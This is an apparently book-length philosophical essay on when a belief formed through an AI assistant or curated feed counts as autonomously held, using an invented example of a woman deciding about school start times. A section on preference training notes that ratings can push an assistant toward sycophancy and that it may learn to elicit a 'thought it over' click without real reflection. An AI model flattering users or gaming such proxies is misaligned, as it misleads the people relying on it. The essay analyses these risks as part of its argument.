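# What Makes a Belief Acquired Through AI Autonomously Held

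## What it means to hold a belief autonomously when an AI supplied it

Epistemic autonomy is the governing of one's own beliefs. The idea comes from moral and political philosophy, where an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that are her own and not the product of someone else's manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the proposed conditions for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions concern a person's abilities, such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are her own, which many accounts explain by her capacity to reflect on them and endorse them. Philosophers also apply the word both to a person's life as a whole and to particular parts of it. An addicted smoker may govern her life well overall but have no control over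 her smoking. Likewise, a person can govern her thinking in general and still hold one belief that somebody planted in her.

An AI-mediated belief is one whose content or evidence reached the person mainly through an AI system's selection, summary, answer or advice. Opportunities to form such beliefs are now common. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% said they used chatbots to search for information and 20% said they used them for medical advice. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. These figures measure use, and it is harder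 to say how many beliefs people form as a result.

### Four forms of mediation

Curation, as in a social media feed, is choosing and ordering what a person sees without asserting anything to her. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological feed or the platform's algorithmic one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithmic one ended up calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users began to follow conservative activist accounts that the algorithm had shown them and kept following them after it was turned off. Someone's current feed may therefore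 not reveal where her opinions came from. What these people heard about Trump came from other users, not from the platform itself, but the algorithm affected which users they heard.

Curating someone's evidence can limit their autonomy even when it helps them. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy describes Sally, a juror. The judge keeps some evidence from her because it would probably mislead her. This may help Sally reach the right verdict, but she has no say in which evidence she can weigh.

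A direct answer is different because the assistant states that something is true. This resembles testimony, in which one person tells another that something is so, though philosophers dispute whether a machine can testify. An answer usually involves curation too. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface. Unlike someone scrolling a feed, who at least sees the posts, someone reading an answer may see only what is left after the sorting.

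Advice concerns what a person should do or think, so it requires some ranking of what matters. It can also affect whether she forms a belief at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people with AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Presumably, some of them would otherwise have suspended judgment.

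The last form is help with writing one's own views. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which participants answered survey questions while seeing autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had deliberately slanted. The topics included the death penalty, voting by felons and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, standardized testing in schools. Participants' attitudes moved toward the slant. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, and that warnings about the AI did not help. Most participants did not notice any change in their thinking. It is hard to tell whose belief it is in such cases, because the person takes on the opinion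 while composing her own sentences and has little reason to suspect that it came from elsewhere.

In practice, the forms occur together. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users. One conversation can easily include all three.

### Dana and the school day

Dana, an invented example, lives in a town whose high school starts at 7:30 in the morning. At the beginning of September she has no opinion about that. Over the next month her feed shows her a clip of a sleep researcher, several posts by exhausted parents and a cheerful story about a district that moved its start time to 8:45. She asks an AI assistant whether later starts help students, and it answers that students sleep longer and get better grades. She asks what the town should do, and it recommends the change, then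 helps her draft a letter to the school board. By October Dana believes with some conviction that the school should start later.

Dana's belief has two parts. The factual part is that students would sleep more and their grades would rise. The value part is that these gains are worth what families would have to give up: afternoon daylight for sports, a teenager's shift at the supermarket, and having an older child home in time to look after a younger one. Good studies could in principle settle the factual part, but they couldn't settle the value part on their own, because it depends on how much each of these things should count. This difference may matter for autonomy. Matheson and Lougheed observe that nobody minds deferring to an archaeologist about the age of an artifact, while some philosophers find something wrong with adopting a moral belief merely because someone else says it is true.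 If those philosophers are right, Dana could properly accept the sleep findings from her assistant but should still think about the trade-off herself.

### What autonomy is not

Even if everything the assistant told Dana is true, that does not make the belief her own. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, imagines two women with identical minds, Ann and Beth, who both believe that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro. Ann read it in a book, while scientists brainwashed Beth until her beliefs about Roman history matched Ann's. Both beliefs are true, but only Ann's is autonomous. A belief can also be autonomous but false. Dana's neighbor reads the district's budget, redoes the sums, telephones the bus company, and concludes that a later start would cost nothing. He is wrong because a clerk left one route out of the records that the district and the bus company both use, but he reached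 his belief by his own careful thought.

Justification, meaning good enough grounds for a belief, is harder to separate from autonomy. Carter's argument starts from a story by Keith Lehrer in which a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. The readings are accurate, but Truetemp has no idea why he has these thoughts. Most epistemologists deny that he knows the temperature, and Lehrer's explanation is that he doesn't also believe the process is reliable. Carter therefore imagines a device that implants that belief too and makes Truetemp base his temperature beliefs on it. Other philosophers say Truetemp lacks a proper cognitive ability, one that works together with the rest of his mind, so Carter's next version rewires his mind to integrate the disposition to form these beliefs. Each upgrade adds what Truetemp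 was supposed to lack but gives him no more say in what he believes, so Carter concludes that the missing condition for knowledge is autonomy.

Unlike Truetemp, Dana is not compelled to believe what she does. But her assistant supplied both the conclusion and the reasons for it, so her ability to recite those reasons is weaker evidence that she holds the belief autonomously than it might seem.

*Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's later book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to this argument on the grounds that autonomy might be a requirement on justification itself, in which case the upgraded Truetemp was never justified. Carter concedes in a footnote that there is good reason to think justified belief requires autonomy. Even so, autonomy and justification would be different properties. For example, a gambler who works out for himself that ten losses in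 a row make a win due holds that belief autonomously but for a bad reason.

Philosophers also disagree about whether knowledge requires autonomy. Carter thinks it does, and Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, says Carter's bold new idea is that this requirement is separate from every other condition on knowledge. A few philosophers instead accept that Truetemp knows the temperature. Both sides can agree that autonomy is not enough for knowledge. If a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms a true belief about the time, her belief is reasonable and her own, but she is right by luck.

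Consenting to a source, as Dana did when she opened the app, affects what a person must answer for, but it leaves open whether the resulting belief is autonomous in the sense that matters for knowledge. Carter points out that a driver who willingly takes hallucinogens is responsible for the crash that follows, while a driver whom someone drugged by force is not. Yet Truetemp would know the temperature no better if he had paid for his surgery, though Carter allows that this might change if he also learned how the device works.

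People most often confuse autonomy with independence, and some philosophers have defined it that way. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, describes a supposed ideal of someone who "takes no one else's word for anything", but argues that no sane person could live by it. John Hardwig remarked that if he tried, his beliefs would be uninformed and crude. Catherine Elgin instead equates autonomy with self-government, which allows a great deal of reliance on other people. Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, gives a workable version in which an autonomous person may rely on another's judgment, provided that she has her own reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against contrary evidence. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, go further and argue that the kind of autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. Independence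 also does not guarantee autonomy. A man who consults nobody and believes out of dread that his food is poisoned is independent, but he is not governing his belief. So Dana's reliance on an assistant does not by itself prevent her belief from being autonomous.

### Five candidate criteria

We need a more specific test of whether a belief is Dana's own, and there are five main candidates. Under reflective endorsement, the belief is hers if she stands by it after thinking it over; the informed version also requires that she know how the feed and the assistant led her to it. A criterion of acquisition requires that she formed the belief through her own reasoning, perception and judgment, or at least that she can give it up easily enough when she has good reason to. Counterfactual robustness requires that she would have reached the same belief if the assistant had had a different slant or worded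 its answers differently. Sensitivity to sources requires that her confidence follow their reliability and independence, so that she gives twenty posts repeating one press release the weight of a single post. Understanding requires that she grasp why a later start would help and what its drawbacks would be, well enough to work out what follows if the buses cannot run later. She could easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, she might endorse her belief wholeheartedly in October even though, with a different assistant, she would have come to the opposite view just as wholeheartedly.

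### How developers train an assistant

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which gives it fluency and a lot of information but no settled way of answering a question. Later, in preference training, they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. People cannot rate the millions of answers that training needs, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Many also write principles for its conduct and have another model grade answers against them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues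 (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that grading by written criteria has extended this kind of training to questions where no program can check the answer. Dana's question about what the town ought to do is one of these.

An alignment target is the property developers want a model's behavior to have, and a proxy is the measurable stand-in that training rewards. The target here might be that Dana ends up with a belief of her own. Training can't reward that directly, because a reward has to be based on something recorded, such as the text of the conversation, a rating, a click, or an answer to a later survey. Suppose one assistant takes Dana through both sides of the question and another flatters her first hunch. If she gives both five stars, developers can't use her ratings to steer a model toward the first. If she rates the second higher, her ratings steer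 the model toward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. A criterion of autonomy is therefore useful in training only if someone can collect data that differ depending on whether the criterion is met. Even then, the data are only a proxy. If developers reward a model whenever Dana clicks a button marked "I have thought this over", the model may learn to get her to click it without thinking the question over.

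## Whether relying on another's word, human or machine, costs a person autonomy

Dana took her assistant's word for the sleep research. People take somebody's word for most of what they know about distant places, past centuries and the insides of their own bodies. If that kind of reliance reduces autonomy, then hardly anyone is autonomous about much, and AI has done little to change that.

### The knower who takes nobody's word

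Philosophers usually trace the ideal of the self-reliant knower to the seventeenth century. René Descartes decided to set aside every opinion he could doubt, including what his schoolmasters had taught him, and to rebuild from what he could establish himself. John Locke wrote that we may as well hope to see with other people's eyes as to know by their understandings. In his view, borrowed opinions add nothing to a person's knowledge, even when they are true. A strict follower of Locke would say that Dana knows nothing about teenagers' sleep, however good her source, because she has never studied it herself.

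The ideal of self-reliance may have less support from historical philosophers than its reputation suggests. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, denies that anyone can use the work of Plato, Descartes, Locke or Kant to defend it. Damian Leszczynski, one of the critics she answers, agrees with her about Descartes, whose method is reliable only if God is not a deceiver. On this reading, Descartes was defending trust in one's own faculties, which is compatible with trusting other people's.

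In her 2006 essay on testimony and epistemic authority, Elizabeth Fricker allows that a being with enough time and ability to find out everything for herself might do well to rely on nobody, since relying on others always carries some risk. Humans lack that time and ability, so Fricker sets out when they may properly defer to a speaker. The speaker must be sincere, well enough placed to know, and better placed than the hearer. The hearer must recognize all of this and be unaware of serious testimony to the contrary. Dana's reliance on the sleep researcher in the video clip can meet these conditions without her repeating any of the research.

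On Fricker's argument, refusing to rely on another's word often looks irrational. Suppose a patient knows that a radiologist can read her scan and that she can't, but she still gives her own impression as much weight as the radiologist's. She is ignoring good evidence about whose reading is more likely to be right, so her independence hasn't made her any better at governing her beliefs.

### Authority a person endorses for herself

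Fricker argues that deference is permissible, while Zagzebski argues that self-government requires it. A reflective person wants her beliefs to fit the world and one another. She cannot check her own faculties without using them, so she ultimately has to trust them. Consistency then commits her to some trust in other people, whose faculties are much like hers, so another person's belief gives her a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to believe the same thing. On some subjects she will also find, by the same honest reflection, that another person is more likely than she is to get the truth, which makes that person an authority for her.

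Zagzebski takes the structure of authority from Joseph Raz's political philosophy. Under the pre-emption thesis, the authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons on the question and is not simply added to them. Two further theses set out when this is justified. Under the first, the person must conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out themselves. Under the second, they must judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive their own later reflection than one they work out themselves.

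An adviser's better track record can justify setting aside reasons one already has. Suppose an adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field correctly, Dana answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in every hundred, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those and Dana on 7. If Dana always follows the adviser, she will be right 90% of the time. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell when she is right, she will be right only 80% of the time.

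Arnon Keren objects that a believer has a third option, suspending judgment. If Dana did so whenever she and the adviser disagreed, she would have 63 true beliefs, 3 false ones and 34 questions left open, against 90 true and 10 false if she always deferred. On these numbers, suspending judgment is better only for someone who considers a false belief nearly four times as bad as a true belief is good. Zagzebski replies in a similar way, recalling William James's point about weighing the love of truth against the hatred of error. She adds that an authority can suspend judgment too, in which case the follower should do the same.

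Trent Dougherty has a deeper objection. He sees no reason to discard evidence one already has, and he doubts that people can. He treats an expert's word as more evidence, to be weighed with the rest. The arithmetic partly supports him. When Dana and her adviser agree, they are right about 95% of the time, but when they disagree, the adviser is right only 79% of the time. If Dana lets the adviser's answer replace everything else, she will be 90% confident in both situations, which is too confident when they disagree. Pre-emption does even worse if she knows something the adviser doesn't, such as that the town's only bus company is about to close. Zagzebski grants that authority comes in degrees and that the psychology of pre-emption needs study. It seems safest to keep her claim that a self-governing person can let an authority settle a question, but drop the demand that the person's own reasons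 then count for nothing.

Zagzebski says that a machine could be an authority of this kind. In her view, authority doesn't depend on an act of telling, because someone who knows better than Dana how to reach the truth knew it before saying anything. So even a GPS system can be authoritative for a driver. But a driver soon finds out whether the GPS was right, while Dana may never learn whether the assistant was right about grades, so she has much less evidence for judging its reliability.

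Under the second thesis, an assistant raises a problem that a GPS does not, because Dana will do much of her later reflecting in conversation with the same assistant. Her belief may survive that reflection because the assistant keeps supplying arguments for it, in which case its survival is little evidence that she was right to defer.

Another critic, Benjamin McMyler, argues that authority in the full sense is a relation between persons. Zagzebski largely agrees. She thinks this explains why people have worried that authority threatens autonomy but have not worried in the same way about navigation systems, since obeying a person means submitting to somebody. A chatbot is hard to classify because it converses as a person would, and users may well feel some of the pull of another person's judgment, but it is doubtful that there is anybody to submit to.

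### Dependence as part of thinking well

Neil Levy (2023) thinks the name "intellectual autonomy" has misled people. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, he imagines a planet whose philosophers count "shouting down" among the intellectual virtues. When a visitor objects, they explain that the virtue means choosing well whom to refuse to listen to, and when, and that it often calls for respectful listening. Levy thinks philosophers on Earth are in a similar position. They praise intellectual autonomy and then explain that it mostly means relying on others well, but the public hears an invitation to "do your own research".

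Levy would replace the term "intellectual autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", which he borrows from Heather Battaly and which means a disposition to think with other people and to consult them. Battaly keeps both virtues because she thinks a person can fail in one without failing in the other. One of her examples is someone who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, although nobody is currently in a position to know. Battaly says this person thinks for herself too much but doesn't consult too little, as no reliable person is available to consult. Levy answers that she has consulted too little, because the question depends on astronomy, evolutionary theory and several other fields, and a layperson could only find out that nobody knows by asking experts.

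The interdependent thinker is selective about which of other people's beliefs she adopts. She looks for signs of competence and expert agreement, asks whether a speaker's values give her reason to expect honest treatment, and notices implausible claims. Levy contrasts this with a stricter account by Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, on which a person governed by an outside source is autonomous only if she has made the source her own by understanding it deeply. He objects that few people understand anything that well outside a narrow specialty. Many religious believers, for example, know that their God is supposed to be everywhere at once, yet they spontaneously picture him finishing one task before starting another. People also tend to find that they can't explain things they thought they understood. And someone who understood a field completely would have little need to defer to anybody about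 it.

Levy argues persuasively against the stricter account, but his own account is hard to turn into a test for single beliefs. He says that deference is never *mere* deference, and that even members of cults assess whether their leaders' teachings are plausible. If so, almost every belief taken on trust involves some intelligence, and the test has to be how much intelligence the person used and how well she used it. Levy is also describing a character trait, and someone who has it may still accept a claim uncritically when she is tired.

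The signs he lists are also weaker when the source is an assistant. It can write just as fluently when it is wrong. It can report that experts agree, but Dana has only its word for that. It may seem to share her values because raters rewarded answers that agreed with their own views. How well people can monitor a source under these conditions is a separate question about sensitivity to sources.

Relational theories hold that some social relations are necessary for autonomy. In *A relational account of intellectual autonomy*, Elzinga (2020) argues that a person is intellectually autonomous only if she sees herself as the equal of the people with whom she inquires and shares knowledge. Suppose Dana has a sister who has heard all her life that she is no good with figures. The sister reads one of the sleep studies, notices that it covers only private schools, and says nothing because she assumes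 she must have misunderstood. She is able to judge the study but doesn't feel entitled to. She would probably defer to an assistant's answer for the same reason.

An assistant could help someone like her by taking her objection seriously. It could also flatter her, which might leave her feeling just as entitled to her opinion even though no one had tested it. Many people with wild theories are also very sure of their own standing. Elzinga's condition is therefore more plausible as a necessary condition for autonomy than as a sufficient one.

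Carter and Levy consider the social and technological sides together in their book, which MIT Press published on October 13, 2026. They oppose what they regard as a Cartesian ideal of self-sufficient knowledge. In their view, people manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and the influence of others, so autonomy is "deeply scaffolded". The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, which Levy leads with Carter as co-investigator, uses "scaffolding" to mean the supports in a person's environment on which her autonomy depends, including information, cognitive tools and other people. The project also aims to determine when such scaffolding stops supporting a person's agency and becomes paternalistic.

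If Carter and Levy are right, Dana might be more autonomous with her assistant than without it. On her own she might have had only the feed and her neighbors' complaints, whereas the assistant could find her the best study on each side and explain the statistics. But she did not use it that way, so her actual belief about the school day may not be autonomous. The claim that autonomy needs some dependence removes a general objection to AI-mediated belief, but it doesn't settle which forms of dependence are good.

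In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) propose that epistemic autonomy has four stereotypical features, each of which comes in degrees: figuring things out oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's cognitive competences, and believing conscientiously. A stereotypical feature is typical but not required. Flight is a stereotypical feature of birds, for example, but penguins are birds and can't fly. So a belief could presumably be quite autonomous even if its holder figured out very little of it.

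Their main example is the writing assistant Grammarly. Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses it as a nine-year-old, but her autonomy remains high when she uses it as a professional editor. The child and the editor could both accept the same correction to the same sentence. The editor would have noticed if the correction had spoiled the meaning, and she could have refused it, while the child has little choice but to click. A developer who looked only at the text and the click would see no difference between the two users.

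Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which a person keeps up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on the tool. If the editor accepts corrections for ten years without thinking about them, she may still believe she could have refused them, long after she has lost the skill to do so. A user's confidence in her own independence is then poor evidence that she is independent.

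A weakness of the graded account is that it gives no obvious way to add up the four features. Dana figured out little about sleep, had middling reasons to trust the assistant and was fairly conscientious. Another person might have worked hard on the question but had terrible reasons for trusting his sources. The account lets us compare how autonomous their beliefs are if one person does at least as well as the other on every feature, but it is less helpful when each does better on different ones.

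### What is left of independence

Reaching a belief without help is therefore much too strict a criterion for whether a single belief is autonomously held. Such independence may still be one good feature among several, as Bracker and van Woudenberg hold.

Autonomy does seem to require a more modest independence in deciding what to trust. Suppose Dana wonders whether her assistant is reliable about education research, asks the assistant, and accepts its yes. She has no better reason to trust that answer than the answers it is supposed to support. She needs some grounds for trust that come from elsewhere. She might open one of the studies, ask a teacher, or remember how the assistant did on questions whose answers she later learned. A few such grounds are enough, and they can come from other people. Without any, it is hard to say that she governs her own reliance, because the assistant determines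 both what she believes and when she should believe it.

Independence also benefits groups in a way that has little to do with any one member's autonomy. Levy mentions the Condorcet jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead defer to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the assistant is.

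A town therefore has a reason to want some residents to work things out for themselves, even if each of them would do better by deferring. Levy concedes that independent thinkers might benefit groups in a way that interdependent thinkers don't. He replies that dissent mostly helps when institutions such as peer review make it useful, and that people who dissent through such institutions are still thinking with others. That seems right about science, but it is less reassuring about a town where everyone asks the same assistant in private without learning that their neighbors did too.

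### Can a chatbot tell anyone anything?

The discussion so far has treated an AI assistant as one more source, like a doctor or an encyclopedia. But the arguments for relying on other people may depend on facts about people. Philosophers disagree about what gives a hearer the right to believe what someone tells her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* raises the issue of whether she needs some evidence that the speaker is reliable, or whether the speaker's actual reliability is enough. The main theories imply different answers when the speaker is a chatbot.

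Reductionists hold that a hearer's right to believe what she is told comes from ordinary evidence. She has seen or remembers enough about speakers to infer that what she hears is probably true. Anti-reductionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, think testimony is itself a source of warrant. They often object that reductionism is too individualist because, on that view, only someone who autonomously evaluates and endorses what she hears can gain knowledge from it.

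Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, formulates the anti-reductionist view as a hearer's presumptive right to assume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. "Someone told me so" is then a full justification. One argument for such a right is that people do get knowledge from testimony but generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must be entitled to trust without that confirmation.

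Fricker argues that an adult hearer needs evidence only that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular remark, and that the hearer can often get it. She calls this position local reductionism. She agrees that nobody could check testimony as a whole, because children acquire their language and their first picture of the world by trusting what adults tell them.

As a first approximation, Fricker counts a speaker as trustworthy about a claim on some occasion if the claim would be true were the speaker to assert it then. The subjunctive makes this stronger than the condition that either the speaker doesn't assert the claim or the claim is true. Every true claim satisfies that weaker condition automatically, so even a compulsive liar satisfies it when he says that Paris is in France. Someone who knew geography could know that it held while knowing nothing about the liar. Knowing that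 Fricker's condition holds normally requires knowledge of the speaker, such as his character and circumstances.

This definition doesn't require the source to have a mind. A good thermometer satisfies it, because if it were to read 21 degrees, the room would be at 21 degrees. A local reductionist can therefore start from "the assistant's answer states that students sleep longer" without deciding whether the assistant asserted anything. She does need evidence that this answer, on this subject, would be true. That is a demanding requirement for users, because a good overall record isn't enough. An assistant might be right about 95% of general questions but only 60% of questions about particular school districts, and Dana would want to know which figure applies to her question.

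The presumptive right is harder to extend to AI assistants. Its defenders sometimes argue that a disposition to trust is essential to language, and this argument might cover an assistant's answers, since they are in language. But if the right depends on speakers generally trying to say what they believe, it can't be extended until someone shows that an assistant has beliefs and tries to express them. Even if the right did apply, most users have heard that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which might count as a special circumstance that defeats it. Fricker thinks the presumptive right is too generous even for human speakers, and calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Extending it to chatbots would also let Dana justify everything she believes about the school day by saying that the assistant told her so.

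A third theory, the assurance view, starts from what happens between speaker and hearer. Richard Moran is its best-known defender, and Zagzebski says that her account of testimony is similar to his. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something gives her assurance that it is true, in addition to any evidence her words provide, and so takes responsibility for its truth. The hearer is entitled to rely on her for that reason, and can blame her if it turns out to be false. A footprint in a flower bed may be excellent evidence that someone was there, but it would make no sense for a detective to resent the footprint if it misled him.

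If an assistant can't take responsibility for its answer, then on the assurance view it has not told Dana anything, though the answer may still be evidence, like the footprint. If she treats the answer as someone's word, she would mistakenly feel that someone else shares responsibility for its being right, and that could lead her to check it less than she would check an instrument reading.

Perhaps the company behind the assistant gives the assurance instead, at least when the assistant answers questions about the company's own business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An airline can sensibly stand behind statements about its own refund policy. It is much less plausible that the maker of a general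 assistant vouches for each of its answers on sleep, grades and bus routes. Many such companies display a notice that the assistant can make mistakes, which is close to refusing to give assurance.

Ori Freiman has argued that beliefs formed by using an AI assistant fit neither of two familiar categories, beliefs from instruments and beliefs from testimony. Someone who forms a belief from an instrument interprets a sign, such as the height of a column of mercury, whereas an assistant's user forms her belief from the content of sentences. Beliefs from testimony are also based on sentences, but philosophers have generally assumed that a human being is behind them. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based belief", in which the source is not human but the content is a statement in ordinary language.

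The new category describes the situation accurately but doesn't yet establish when such a belief is justified or whose it is. One reason to want the category is that a source can do more when it can converse. Unlike a thermometer, the assistant can respond to Dana's doubts by giving a reason, answering her objection to it, and suggesting what she might ask next. An account that treats these exchanges as meter readings leaves out most of the ways they could help her reasoning or take it over.

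Bell (2026) proposes instead that we model AI as a testifier. We can do this without settling whether an assistant really asserts anything, just as an economist can model a firm as a single decision-maker without thinking that the firm has a mind. This approach has the advantage that the old questions about witnesses carry over. Dana can usefully ask whether the assistant is competent on the subject, whether it tends to shade the truth and in whose favor, and whether it has contradicted itself. The approach is weakest on responsibility, where it could encourage the misplaced reliance that the assurance view warns about.

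The choice of theory may matter less in judging Dana's autonomy than it seems. Reductionism, Freiman's category and the testifier model are all compatible with requiring that at least some of her grounds for trusting the assistant come from outside it. Only an unrestricted presumptive right to believe what one is told would exempt her from this requirement, and it is doubtful that such a right covers machines.

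### Curation, where nobody says anything

Dana's feed fits these theories less easily than her assistant does. Each post, whether from the sleep researcher or an exhausted parent, is ordinary testimony. But nobody told her that the posts were a fair sample, so on that point there was no assertion she had a presumptive right to believe and no assurance she could rely on.

Fricker's definition of trustworthiness doesn't rule out the problem either. Every post in the feed could meet it, in that none would have made its claim unless the claim were true. Dana would then have true beliefs about particular districts but a badly mistaken impression of districts in general.

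For example, suppose Dana reads five cheerful stories about districts that moved to a later start, and wonders whether about 90% of such districts are happy with the change or only 50%. If the stories were a random sample, the probability of all five districts being happy would be 0.59 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so the stories would favor the first by about 19 to 1. But if her feed shows only cheerful stories, she would have seen five of them in either case, and they favor neither. The stories look the same whether or not the feed filters them, but their value as evidence depends on that selection, which she can't see.

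The feed responds reliably, but mostly to predictions about what Dana will look at or share, so it is not an instrument for measuring what she is forming a belief about. Using it to learn about school districts is like judging a restaurant's hygiene by its queue, which may be related to hygiene but doesn't measure it.

Some curators vouch for their choices. A newspaper editor who puts a story on the front page in effect claims that it is important, and readers can complain when it isn't. A librarian who compiled a reading list on later start times would make a similar claim. In these cases, something like the assurance view can apply to the selection itself. Nobody sees the selection in Dana's personalized feed before she does, so nobody could have vouched for it. An assistant's summary is somewhere in between, because it makes statements but also leaves things out, and a theory of testimony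 covers only the statements.

Theories of reliance therefore need an addition to cover curated beliefs. Fricker's conditions and Zagzebski's theses both concern whether to believe a source about a claim. Dana could judge that correctly for every post she read and still have lost control of her belief, because nothing prompted her to ask why she was reading those posts and not others.

### Handing over the inquiry or the belief

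People can also differ in how much of the work they hand over. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call it belief offloading when a person lets an AI system form and uphold a belief for them, and they distinguish this from delegation. Someone who delegates hands over only the inquiry. Dana might ask the assistant to find the five largest studies of school start times and list what each measured, then read the list and make up her mind. If instead she asks what she should think about start times and adopts the answer, she has offloaded the belief.

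The line between delegating an inquiry and delegating a belief is less sharp than it sounds. When Dana asks for the five largest studies of start times, the assistant has to decide what counts as such a study, and its list may leave her only one reasonable conclusion. She would still draw that conclusion herself, but the assistant's selection would already have determined it. Delegating an inquiry always means letting someone else decide what to leave out. How far Dana has also delegated her belief depends on whether she could have noticed a poor list.

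A person can offload the maintenance and revision of a belief as well as its formation. Suppose that in November a coach tells Dana that practice would end after dark. She might think about his point, or she might paste it into the assistant and send him the reply. In the second case, the assistant is maintaining the belief it formed. Suppose too that a newer version of the assistant gives a more cautious answer about grades, and Dana becomes more cautious the same day without asking why. Then the assistant is also revising her belief. Someone could offload any of these jobs without the others. A man who got an opinion from a chatbot years ago, and has argued for it in his own words ever since, offloaded its formation but maintains it himself.

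A test of autonomy that ruled out all offloading would also rule out relying on textbooks. A chemistry student reads that ethanol boils at about 78 degrees Celsius. She did nothing to form this belief except read the sentence. If a friend disputes it, she will look it up again, and if the next edition prints a corrected figure, she will adopt it. She relies on the book to form, maintain and revise her belief. Yet very few people would say that she has lost control of her mind, and it would be unreasonable for her to insist on distilling ethanol herself before believing the figure.

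So either ordinary trust in a textbook is belief offloading, or offloading needs some further condition. The first option seems better. Offloading is then a neutral description, and whether it reduces a person's autonomy depends on the circumstances. The student's circumstances are good. Everyone in her class has the same page, so someone is likely to notice a misprint. Teachers chose the book, and chemists would object if it were wrong. Her question also has a definite answer, and how she ought to live doesn't depend on her having worked it out herself.

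A textbook also can't respond to the student's doubts. If she suspects an error, she has to ask a teacher, check a second book or use a thermometer. Dana can question the same source she doubts, and will usually get a fluent answer within seconds. That answer may be correct, and it may be the best explanation available. But if Dana always does this, she will have fewer occasions to acquire the independent grounds for trust that the student picks up without trying.

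The difference lies in how people use human and machine sources, and relying on a human source can do more harm to autonomy. A student whose only book was printed by her sect, and who may not ask outsiders about it, is worse off than Dana. When Dana asks her AI assistant for the boiling point of ethanol, she relies on it completely, but this does little harm to her autonomy.

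## Reflective endorsement: would the believer stand by the belief?

If someone asked the chemistry student whether she stood by her belief about ethanol, she would think for a moment and say yes. Perhaps that is enough to make the belief hers, even though all she did to form it was read a sentence. Reflective endorsement is the simplest of the candidate criteria and comes from a debate about desires.

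### From desires to beliefs

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires move them. Pomona College's teaching notes on the essay set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and it becomes a second-order volition when the person also wants that first-order desire to move her to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, but it does, so he can say that the force behind his action is not his own. A willing addict is delighted with his craving, and Frankfurt says he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have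 had the craving whatever he thought of it.

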